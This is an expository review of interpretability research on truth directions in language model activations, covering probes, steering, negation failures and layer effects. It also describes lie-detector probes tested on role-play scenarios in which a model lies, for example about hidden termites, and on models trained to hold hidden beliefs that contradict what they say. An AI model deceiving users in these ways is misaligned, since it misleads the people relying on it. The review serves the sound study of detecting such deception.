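In 2023, Marks and Tegmark analyzed the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the simple datasets, true and false statements separated visibly within the first two components, even though the method doesn't use the labels. After they removed the top few components, logistic regression could barely separate true statements from false ones. Truth, or something close to it, is therefore one of the main ways in which these activations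 differ, which is surprising given how much else a sentence contains.

It is partly a result of the narrow datasets, though. When every statement has the same template, little varies besides the names and the truth value. The company statements use three templates, and their activations formed three clusters, one for each template. For "larger than" statements, the top component seemed to track the size of the gap between the two numbers. Marks and Tegmark limited the numbers to 51 through 99 because, with a wider range, the sizes of the numbers would have dominated the plot.

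### Transfer between topics

A probe that separates true from false statements about cities might rely on a feature like "this city is associated with this country", which would be useless for comparing numbers. Marks and Tegmark consider the hypothesis that the model has only features of this kind, each correlated with truth on one topic, and no general truth direction.

Transfer tests are evidence against this hypothesis. In the 2023 study, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever training method was used. It is hard to think of a feature the two topics share other than truth, or something very close to it such as "commonly accepted".

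It is less clear which method generalises best. When the training data consisted of city statements and their negations, mass-mean probes averaged 86% across the test datasets, CCS 84% and logistic regression 73%. The first version therefore concluded that mass-mean probes generalise better than the alternatives. The revision, with newer models, claims only that they generalise as well as other methods, and bases its argument for them on steering. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) later used their own software framework to recompute 24 of the accuracies for mass-mean and logistic regression probes. They reproduced most of the original pattern, but the largest difference from an original figure was 10.5 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two methods on one dataset probably means little.

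The accuracies also depend on how the test data are centred. Marks and Tegmark centre each test dataset on its own average, so a score of zero always falls in the middle of the data. This is a good cut-off because about half of the statements in each dataset are true. Someone checking a single new statement would have no such average. Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets did not determine a good constant term, and they left that problem open. Their results are therefore evidence about the direction, but an actual detector would also need a cut-off.

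In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of why training on text might produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. In such data, knowing that the earlier statement was false helps to predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, then learned over a much longer period to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error further. The experiment shows that a truth direction can arise in this way, and tests on pretrained models gave the idea some support, though real models may have reached a similar result in other ways.

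### The effect of scale

The revised paper limits its main claim to models of sufficient scale. Marks and Tegmark suggest that language models represent more abstract features as they get larger. In their view, a small model mostly represents surface features of the text, a medium-sized one represents something like a close association between the things a statement mentions, and only a large one represents a feature general enough to be called "truth". They see a similar progression across the layers of a single model, where true and false statements that join two claims separate in later layers than simpler statements do.

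The account fits the finding that statements on different topics share a direction more clearly in the larger LLaMA-2 models, but it is based on three models from one family. The paper's first version reported that many of its results seemed to hold in the original LLaMA-7B too, so 7 billion parameters may not be a firm lower limit. Larger size also doesn't make everything simpler, since the 70B model was the one that did not gather information about Spanish statements over the full stop.

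### Measuring the effect on the model's answers

In the steering experiments, Marks and Tegmark gave the model several Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unlabelled one such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'." They then shifted the model's activations over the end of that statement and recorded the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. The directions of the shifts came from other datasets, mostly the city statements, so the experiments tested both steering and transfer to a new topic.

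They report the result as a normalized indirect effect. Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For a shift that should make false statements look true,

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D^{*}_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}},$$

where the star marks the run with the shift. A value of 0 means that the shift had no effect. At 1, the model answers about the false statements just as it normally would about true ones. For the opposite shift, the numerator is the drop in $D$ on true statements.

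| Direction, LLaMA-2-13B | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |

A direction computed from statements about city locations thus closed most of the gap on statements about Spanish vocabulary, but only when it was the mass-mean direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the experiment in the last row and got 0.88 and 0.98. Their result confirms the calculation, though they used the same model and data.

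The intervention added the mass-mean direction from one layer at both positions around the final full stop in every layer from 8 to 14. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so by layer 14 it has received the full difference between the true and false means seven times. An effect near 1 therefore doesn't mean that adding this difference once is enough to change the model's answer.

The 2023 experiment points the same way. It shifted only layer 10 of LLaMA-13B and tried a range of strengths for each direction, where a strength of 1 moves the average false statement to the score of the average true one. Without a shift, $D$ was −0.45 for false statements and 0.55 for true ones. The gap is exactly 1, so the published results convert easily to the later measure:

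| Direction, LLaMA-13B | Best strength | False to true | Best strength | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 15 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Cities, mass-mean | 4 | 0.70 | 6 | 1.32 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 47 | 0.84 | 17 | 0.73 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 15 | 0.88 | 9 | 1.34 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 46 | 0.86 | 13 | 1.14 |

Values over 1 mean that the model labeled the shifted true statements as false more confidently than it did ordinary false statements. In the strongest case, the shift took the model from a 77% probability of "TRUE" to an 89% probability of "FALSE".

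The advantage of the mass-mean direction looks smaller in these figures than in the revision. With a strong enough push, logistic regression nearly matched it at making false statements look true, but remained far worse at making true statements look false. So the very low values of 0.13 and 0.19 in the revision are probably due partly to a push that was too weak for those directions. Needing a stronger push is still a disadvantage, since a direction that needs 47 times the expected strength mostly moves the activation somewhere other than towards truth, much as (1, −0.8) does in the two-coordinate example. All the values in the 2023 table are somewhat inflated, because the search for the best strength used the same statements as the final score.

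To test whether such shifts simply make the model more likely to answer "TRUE" to any statement, Marks and Tegmark applied the 2023 shifts at the end of the other statements in the prompt. Shifting there had no effect on the answer, which is good evidence that a shift at the statement in question changes how the model judges that statement.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad got a much less favourable result with a different test, using 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They shifted the activation at the last token before the claim was complete, such as "in" in "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. Their measure, the normalized interaction effect, has the same abbreviation (NIE) as Marks and Tegmark's, but the numbers are not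 comparable.

At the stronger of two doses, the mean-difference direction had the weakest effect of the four methods, 0.155. The effect was 0.334 for a support vector machine and 0.411 for a method that models truth and polarity separately. It was largest, 0.439, for the paper's own probe, which learns from all the tokens of a statement. The mean-difference direction had a statistically significant effect in 24 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 41 for the paper's probe.

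The position of the shift cannot explain the whole difference, because the support vector machine and the polarity method also learned from final tokens. The sizes of the shifts might explain some of it, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set each size by the spread of that probe's scores, which does not make the shifts equally large. But the two experiments also differ in that one measures how the model judges a finished statement, while the other measures what the model writes next. The mass-mean direction may well be good for the first purpose and poor for the second.

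Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested the probe on statements that a model could not know to be true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. They used the corrected version and let it abstain when a score was unlike those of known true and false statements. On city statements in Llama-3-8B, the probe separated true from false well, but it also confidently classified most of the invented statements as true or false. A high score from a probe trained on only two classes is therefore weak evidence that the model has any information about the claim.

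### A control for probable text

The probability of the text remained a confound, though Marks and Tegmark had some direct evidence that probable text can be false. Given the words "China is not a country in", LLaMA-13B's top prediction was "Asia", which makes the statement false. The model also assigned a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

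For a more systematic test, they built a dataset called "likely". LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens with no prompt, including a market report on knitted sweaters and a programmer's question about Python. The last token of each passage was either the one the model rated most likely or the one it rated hundredth most likely. Because the passages make no simple factual claims, a probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending learns about probability and has little chance to learn about truth.

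In the 2023 study, probes trained on "likely" did worse on the factual datasets than probes trained on true and false statements. They clearly beat chance on city statements, where true statements are much more probable than false ones. They generally did poorly elsewhere, particularly on negated statements, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, and on number comparisons, where probability and truth are almost unrelated. This is convincing evidence that the activations contain information about truth beyond the probability of the text.

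The steering results with "likely" are much harder to interpret. Logistic regression trained on it behaved as a control should. Its direction had the opposite of the intended effect on false statements, and on true ones it needed a strength of 49 to close 0.56 of the gap. But the mass-mean direction from "likely" closed 0.68 of the gap on false statements and 0.74 on true ones. The 0.68 matches the result for the logistic regression direction trained on city statements with actual truth labels. The first version called the effects of "likely" small and inconsistent, which hardly fits these figures. In the revision, the mass-mean direction from "likely" again steered well but classified badly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

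The two-coordinate example suggests one possible explanation. The direction (1, 2) is a poor probe, with an AUROC of about 0.67, because it adds the topic noise from both coordinates. But adding it to an activation raises the first coordinate by 1, just as adding (1, 0) would. To steer the model, a direction only needs to overlap with the one the model uses, but to classify statements well it must also avoid the noise. If probable text and true statements share part of their direction in the model, a probability direction could change the model's verdicts and still be useless for telling true statements from false ones.

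Alternatively, a statement's probability may partly cause the model's answer. Either way, successful steering alone cannot show that a direction represents truth. The case for the city direction depends on whether it also classifies statements on other topics.

### The same control with centroids

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use the "likely" dataset for a new purpose. They argue that activations are the wrong place to look for features, because a direction can perfectly separate two kinds of input even if later layers don't use it. They propose replacing each activation with a *centroid*, which describes how part of the network responds to that input.

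A component's centroid is calculated from its Jacobian $J$, the table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Summing the entries over all outputs gives the centroid, $J^\top \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The centroid has as many coordinates as the component's input, so a mass-mean probe can use it without any other change.

An experiment on images of clothing shows why this might help. Walker and colleagues coloured the images and varied how closely the colour matched the type of clothing. A linear probe could recover the colour from the network's activations even when the colour was useless for the task. It could recover the colour from the centroids only to the extent that the colour helped the network classify the clothing.

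Mass-mean probes for truth were trained on the "likely" dataset, using either activations or centroids from the feed-forward block of layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. When tested on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, the centroid probes transferred better. Extracting the centroids took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for the activations.

Walker and colleagues overstate this result when they take it as confirmation that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. Marks and Tegmark built the "likely" dataset so that a probe's failure to transfer from it would show that truth is more than probability. A probability probe that transfers well to truth may have found a feature that the two share, but centroids may also mix the two together more than activations do. The negated statements and number comparisons are the best place to tell these explanations apart, because a pure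 probability probe should perform at or below chance on them. A more direct test would train centroid probes on the true and false statements themselves and compare them with ordinary mass-mean probes on new topics.

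## Why probes fail on negated statements

Marks and Tegmark added negated statements to their training data because earlier probes had failed on them. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had tested two published methods for reading truth from activations, and neither worked on sentences containing "not".

### Two methods that failed

The first method, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a small neural network on statements labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers, using the activations at the last word of each statement in layers 52, 56 and 60. They had seven datasets on subjects such as animals, chemical elements and companies. To test on one dataset, they trained ten networks on the other six and kept the most accurate.

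They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training data | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
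| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Five of the six scores without the extra training data are below chance, some far below. Something in the activations separated true negated statements from false ones, but the probes tended to reverse the labels.

The extra training data for the negated facts were the same facts without "not", plus 550 negated statements about companies. For the negated companies, the roles were swapped. Levinstein and Herrmann found the small improvement surprising, but the 550 negated statements were only about 3% of the training data, which also included about 16,000 affirmative statements.

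The second method, CCS, takes a statement and its negation, without labels, and trains a probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term of the CCS loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe for truth would meet both conditions, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Levinstein and Herrmann mostly got the latter. At layer 60, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score for CCS. They had taken the usual precaution of standardising the activations of affirmative and negated sentences separately, but it didn't help.

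### Properties that accompany truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more data would not remove the underlying problem. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, which excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". In the remaining statements, many other properties coincide with truth. A probe could learn "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" and do very well on the test set. Such a probe might even do better than a real truth probe if some labels are wrong. For example, one of the datasets includes the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but is not clearly true.

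CCS does not use labels, but its consistency condition still cannot distinguish truth from a property such as being both true and commonly believed. The probability that a sentence has this property and the probability that it does not (because it is false or not commonly believed) sum to 1, just as they do for truth.

They also doubt that an accurate probe necessarily shows what a model believes. Suppose someone predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's opinions. On this view, a pattern of activations counts as the model's representation of truth only if the model also uses it, which steering experiments are meant to test.

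The negation results are good evidence that these particular probes had learned something other than truth, but they don't show what the probes had learned or whether a better probe would also fail.

### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the failure. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B and repeated the analysis on LLaMA-2-13B-chat, Gemma-7B-Instruct and the base version of LLaMA-3-8B. They read the activations at each statement's final full stop, using the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group (layer 12 in LLaMA-3-8B).

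The statements covered six topics. Two of them, cities and Spanish words, came from Marks and Tegmark. The others were chemical symbols (186 statements), classes of animals (164), inventors' home countries (406) and assorted scientific facts (561). Each topic also had a negated version, and versions that joined two claims with "and" or "or".

Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation of an affirmative or negated statement as

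$$a = \mu + t\,G + t\,p\,P.$$

Here $t$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. $\mu$ is the average activation for that dataset. $G$ is the general truth direction, which always points from false to true. $P$ is the polarity-dependent direction. Among affirmative statements it also points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

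The product $t\,p$ equals +1 for affirmative true statements, such as "Paris is in France", and for negated false ones, such as "Paris is not in France". Both examples pair a city with the country it is in, so $P$ may represent what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", a feature unaffected by the word "not".

Bürger and colleagues estimated $G$ and $P$ by least squares, with equal numbers of statements from each dataset. When they left one topic out of training, $G$ accurately classified both the affirmative and negated statements on that topic. $P$ classified the affirmative statements well but misclassified almost all the negated ones.

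Two directions seem to capture most of the variation related to truth. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of true and false statements separately in each dataset, then ran a principal component analysis on the averages. For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. After they added negated statements, it took two components to explain a similar share, and these were close to $G$ and $P$, with cosines of 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" or "or" did not produce a third large component.

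Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated into true and false along $G$ alone, as if they had no polarity. Bürger and colleagues therefore prefer to use $G$ and $P$ rather than one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones.

### What the two directions do to a mass-mean probe

The equation predicts what a mass-mean probe learns from each kind of training data. Among affirmative statements $p$ is 1, so the true ones average $\mu + G + P$ and the false ones $\mu - G - P$. The mass-mean direction is the difference:

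$$\theta_{\text{aff}} = 2(G + P).$$

Among negated statements the sign of $P$ changes:

$$\theta_{\text{neg}} = 2(G - P).$$

If the data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, with half of each true, $P$ cancels and the result is

$$\theta_{\text{bal}} = 2G.$$

With such data, the least-squares estimate of $G$ is exactly half the difference between the true and false averages. Bürger and colleagues' general direction therefore differs from a mass-mean direction only in length.

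Now take a probe trained on affirmative statements and test it on negated ones. The gap between its average scores on true and false negated statements is

$$\theta_{\text{aff}} \cdot \theta_{\text{neg}} = 4(G+P)\cdot(G-P) = 4\left(|G|^2 - |P|^2\right).$$

The terms containing $G \cdot P$ cancel, so the result does not depend on the angle between the two directions. On negated statements, the probe works if $G$ is longer than $P$, performs at chance if they are equally long, and swaps true and false if $P$ is longer.

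A small numerical example confirms this. Let $\mu$ be zero, $G$ be (3, 0), and $P$ take three different lengths. A true negated statement has the activation $G - P$, and a false one has $P - G$.

| $P$ | Affirmative-trained direction | Score, true negated | Score, false negated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (6, 4) | 10 | −10 | Works |
| (0, 3) | (6, 6) | 0 | 0 | Guesses |
| (0, 4) | (6, 8) | −14 | 14 | Reverses |

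The gaps are 20, 0 and −28, as the formula predicts. All three probes work on affirmative statements, where the score of a true statement rises from 26 to 36 to 50. So the probe that looks best on affirmative statements scores false negated statements above true ones. A probe trained on balanced data has the direction (6, 0) and scores true negated statements at 18 and false ones at −18 in all three cases.

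(In this example $G$ and $P$ are at right angles. If they are not, the balanced probe separates negated statements by $4(|G|^2 - G \cdot P)$, so $P$ can still affect the scores even though it has dropped out of the direction.)

The data don't have to be perfectly balanced. If $m$ is the share of affirmative statements minus the share of negated ones, the mass-mean direction is $2(G + mP)$, again assuming that half of each kind is true. With $P$ = (0, 4) and one negated statement for every three affirmative ones, $m$ is 0.5 and the direction is (6, 4). True negated statements then score 2, barely on the right side. If only 3% of the statements were negated, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's data, true negated statements would score about −12. Their probes were neural networks, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests why so few negated examples helped so little.

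A different error appears if the share of true statements differs between affirmative and negated statements. Suppose most of the negated statements in the training data are true. The average activation for true statements then contains more of whatever marks the word "not" than the average for false statements, so the mass-mean direction partly detects that word.

### Which direction is longer

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small Alibaba model studied in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), the polarity-dependent direction $P$ is longer than the general direction $G$. A direction fitted to affirmative statements reached an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated mass-mean directions was −0.415, which makes $P$ about 1.6 times as long as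 $G$ if $G$ and $P$ are at right angles.

Vicidomini also took pairs of true and false statements of both polarities and found the direction along which the members of each pair differed most. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $P$ and 0.157 with $G$. Looking for the largest difference without using polarity labels can therefore lead to the wrong direction even when the data contain negated statements.

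In other models $G$ seems to be longer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe, including mass-mean, on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama-2-7B the probes failed on all six of Bürger and colleagues' topics. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards the four kinds of probe hardly differed, which fits an explanation based on the model's own directions and counts against blaming the complexity of Azaria and Mitchell's networks.

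Further training can reverse how a probe ranks true and false negated statements. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied a probe trained on simple statements to negated ones and measured how far the average score of true statements was above that of false ones, in standard deviations. The distance was −1.28 for the base version of OLMo 2 and −1.43 for the base version of Apertus, two open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the distances were +0.69 and +3.05, respectively. Other probes could separate true and false negated statements perfectly in the base models, so the information was already there. The Apertus base model's answers also tended to rank negated statements backwards, but the study did not check whether the answers and the probe agreed on individual statements.

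How probes perform on negated statements also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that, in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, mostly placing false ones above true ones.

### From the general direction to a lie detector

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) on the general direction $G$. It first estimates $G$ from balanced data, then uses logistic regression to find a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. This polarity direction differs from $P$ because it tracks only polarity, not truth. A final logistic regression combines an activation's positions along $G$ and the polarity direction.

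The second direction moves the cut-off because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different ones. Marks and Tegmark had avoided this problem by centring each test dataset on its own average. TTPD also multiplies the score along $G$ by the square root of the number of tokens, because longer statements tended to lie closer to the middle. Bürger and colleagues call this correction preliminary, and they based it on noisy data from a single topic.

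The table compares TTPD with logistic regression on the full activations and with CCS. It gives average accuracies and standard deviations over repeated training runs on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic left out of training | 93.9 ± 0.3% | 94.5 ± 0.7% | 82.3 ± 5.6% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1 ± 0.4% | 70.2 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 3.6% |
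| Clear lies and honest replies | 95 ± 2% | 79 ± 8% | 73 ± 12% |

When trained on balanced data, logistic regression matched TTPD on a new topic. So balanced data probably matter more than the specialized classifier when the statements resemble those used in training. TTPD has an advantage on new kinds of text, and part of that advantage is greater stability. On number comparisons, for example, it reached 98 ± 1% and 97 ± 2%, compared with 90 ± 15% and 87 ± 13% for logistic regression.

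Later papers found some of the same stability. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on fourteen new datasets. In Gemma-2-9B, TTPD's accuracy levelled off from layer 21, while logistic regression's fluctuated more. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recomputed $G$ in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B and found that it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the prompt contained instructions to deceive.

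The test on lies used 26 role-playing scenarios in two versions. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent selling a house, and a buyer asks about pests. In the first version, the house has hidden termites and the agent badly needs to sell it. In the second, the house has no infestation and the agent has no reason to lie. The reply "No, I don't know of any" is a lie in the first version and honest in the second, so a classifier cannot rely on the words of the reply alone.

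LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct wrote four replies to each of the 52 prompts, and Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand. The 95% figure covers only the 49 clear lies and 55 clear honest replies, half of the total. TTPD detected 90% of the clear lies and 68% of the 18 ambiguous lies. Logistic regression detected 57% of the clear lies, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Later conference slides by Bürger and colleagues give an accuracy of 93.8 ± 1.5% on the scenarios.

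The classifier might also have detected the reason to lie rather than the lie itself, since the model lied in most of the scenarios that gave it a reason to. Bürger and colleagues checked this by looking at honest replies in those scenarios. TTPD classified 90% of them correctly, but there were only six such replies.

Later tests of lie detectors have been less encouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger (2026), collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Both activation probes in that study did much worse on these models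 than on models that lied because of a prompt. The 2024 result therefore shows that $G$ carries over from simple statements to one set of short role-plays, but not that it detects lies in general.

### Why balanced data remove only some confounds

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value, so data balanced between affirmative and negated statements remove a confound that negation leaves unchanged. For example, Paris and France are just as closely associated in "Paris is not in France" as in "Paris is in France". Association therefore correlates positively with truth in the affirmative half of the data and negatively in the negated half, and the two correlations cancel on average. The correlation between text probability and truth mostly cancels for the same reason, but not completely, because it differs in size between the two halves.

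Negating a statement, however, usually reverses whether people believe it as well as whether it is true. Most people believe "Paris is in France" and disbelieve "Paris is not in France". Let $c$ be +1 for a statement that most people believe and −1 for one that they don't, and suppose that it adds $c\,C$ to the activation. In simple factual data $c$ always equals $t$, so the mass-mean direction from balanced data is $2(G + C)$, and adding more negated statements does not remove $C$.

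The probe would go wrong on popular misconceptions and on truths that few people believe, where $c$ is the opposite of $t$. On these statements it separates true from false by $4(|G|^2 - |C|^2)$, which is the earlier formula with belief in place of polarity. To remove this confound, researchers would need to train on such statements with reliable labels. Bürger and colleagues' result does not answer this part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection.

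A confound can also stay hidden because the training data never vary it. Kretschmar, commenting on an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, asked whether $G$ might itself be a mixture that includes, for example, a feature whose relation to truth changes in French text. If all the training statements are in English, such a feature cannot be distinguished from truth, just as $P$ cannot be in affirmative-only data.

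After Bürger and colleagues removed both $G$ and $P$ from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so some remaining feature must correlate with truth on that topic in particular. Negated statements about cities don't necessarily cancel this feature, but other topics dilute it. If six topics have equal numbers of statements, a feature that matters for only one of them enters the average difference at a sixth of its strength.

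Removing a confound can make a direction worse for steering. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, much as they did for affirmative and negated statements. When Marks and Tegmark trained on both kinds of comparison, their probes classified other datasets better, but the mass-mean shift closed only 0.26 of the gap between false and true Spanish statements, compared with 0.71 when they trained on "larger than" alone. A possible reason is that cancelling a large component leaves a shorter vector, so the shift moves the activations less.

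## Which layers carry a usable truth direction

Whether a truth probe handles negated statements depends on the layer it reads as well as on its training data. Most experiments described so far used a single layer, so they could not show this. Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every layer. Their probes are all logistic regressions, so the results may not apply to mass-mean directions.

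### Nine tasks and a probe at every layer

The tasks form three groups, and within each group a statement takes more steps to check as the number rises.

| Task | What the statement claims | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One city is in a given country | 1,594 |
| F1 | One city is not in a given country | 1,594 |
| F2 | Two F0 claims joined by "and" | 1,594 |
| F3 | Exactly 2 cities in a list of 2 are in a given country | 2,000 |
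| F4 | Exactly *k* cities in a list of 5 are in a given country | 2,000 |
| F5 | Exact counts for two countries in a list of 6 | 2,000 |
| A1 | One operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 |
| A2 | Two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 |
| A3 | Three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 |

All the factual tasks draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, so a harder task doesn't require more obscure facts. False arithmetic statements are off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate isn't enough to spot them.

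Poulis and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. At each layer, they took the last token's activations, subtracted the training average, and fitted a direction with no constant term to 70% of the statements. They tested it on the other 30%. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

### Recall first, counting and arithmetic later

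Probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, and the F0 probe reached this level by layer 4. Arithmetic probes improved much later. The probe for single operations (A1) had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12, but separated right from wrong results well by layer 25. Probes for the longer counting tasks, F4 and F5, also improved late.

This order makes sense if the model has to work out a sum or a count before its activations can depend on whether the stated result is right. F3 seems to be an exception because, with two cities and a claimed count of two, the model only needs to check that both cities are in the country, much as in F2.

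Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find where the shortcut stops working. The AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and hardly fell further with four or five. This suggests that length doesn't explain the decline, even though harder statements are also longer. If it did, the fourth and fifth cities should have lowered the AUROC about as much as the third.

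### How the reversal disappears

A near-perfect score at layer 4 is little evidence that the direction is usable. The reversal on negated statements described earlier lasts from layer 4 to layer 10, and the F0 probe transfers well to F1 only from the middle layers onwards. The probe's scores on affirmative statements don't reveal this difference between layers.

Poulis and colleagues explained the change with the general direction $G$ and the polarity-dependent direction $P$ from *Truth is Universal*. At each layer, they measured the share of truth-related variance along each direction. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements separates true from false negated statements by $4(|G|^2 - |P|^2)$, and the measured shares can stand in for the squared lengths in this formula.

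| Layer | Share along $G$ | Share along $P$ | Difference | Prediction for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | −0.28 | Reverses |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 | Guesses |

By layer 16, $G$ explains more variance than $P$, so by the rule the probe should succeed. At layer 7, $P$ is about 1.9 times as long as $G$ if the two directions are at right angles. The probe would then score false negated statements above true ones on average, by a gap 58% (0.28/0.48) as large as the gap between true and false affirmative statements. At a different angle, the 58% would change but the order would still be wrong, provided that each direction's share is the variance along that direction itself.

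Bürger and colleagues found their two-dimensional truth subspace at layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that this subspace reflects a stage the model passes through rather than a universal property of how it represents truth. The measurements support this conclusion for this model, though they show only that the share of $P$ shrinks in later layers, not that $P$ vanishes.

### What carries over to mass-mean directions

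The rule describes mass-mean probes, while the measured reversal comes from logistic regression. The two are related through the within-class covariance $\Sigma$. In the idealised case where logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, its gap on negated statements is

$$4(G+P)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(G-P) = 4\left(G^\top\Sigma^{-1}G - P^\top\Sigma^{-1}P\right).$$

This is the same rule with each direction discounted for the noise along it. Suppose that $G$ and $P$ are equally long, as they seem to be at layer 12, and that the activations vary twice as much along $P$ as along $G$. The mass-mean probe guesses, but the logistic regression already works because it gives $P$ only half the weight. So both kinds of probe should go from reversing to working, though not necessarily at the same layer. (The idealisation is rough here, since the F0 probe has 1,116 training examples and 4,096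 weights.)

Marks and Tegmark found some direct evidence for the same progression in averages when they plotted city statements and their negations at several layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements pointed the opposite way from the one for affirmative statements. The two directions were roughly at right angles at layer 12 and lined up in later layers. The dot product of the two mass-mean directions is $4(|G|^2 - |P|^2)$, so a change in its sign from negative to positive would look like this rotation. They found the directions for these plots without using the truth labels, so logistic regression cannot have caused the rotation.

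If $G$ and $P$ are nearly equal in length around layer 12, small differences between topics would decide which is longer. That may also explain why the probes of Bao and colleagues, which read that layer of Llama-3.1-8B, worked on negated statements for some topics but not others.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found the change at a similar depth. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and compared the two difference vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors were almost at right angles in early layers, began to converge around layer 9, and were closest near layer 15. Early differences between true and false therefore seem to depend also on aspects of the input's form other than polarity.

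### How similar the directions are across layers

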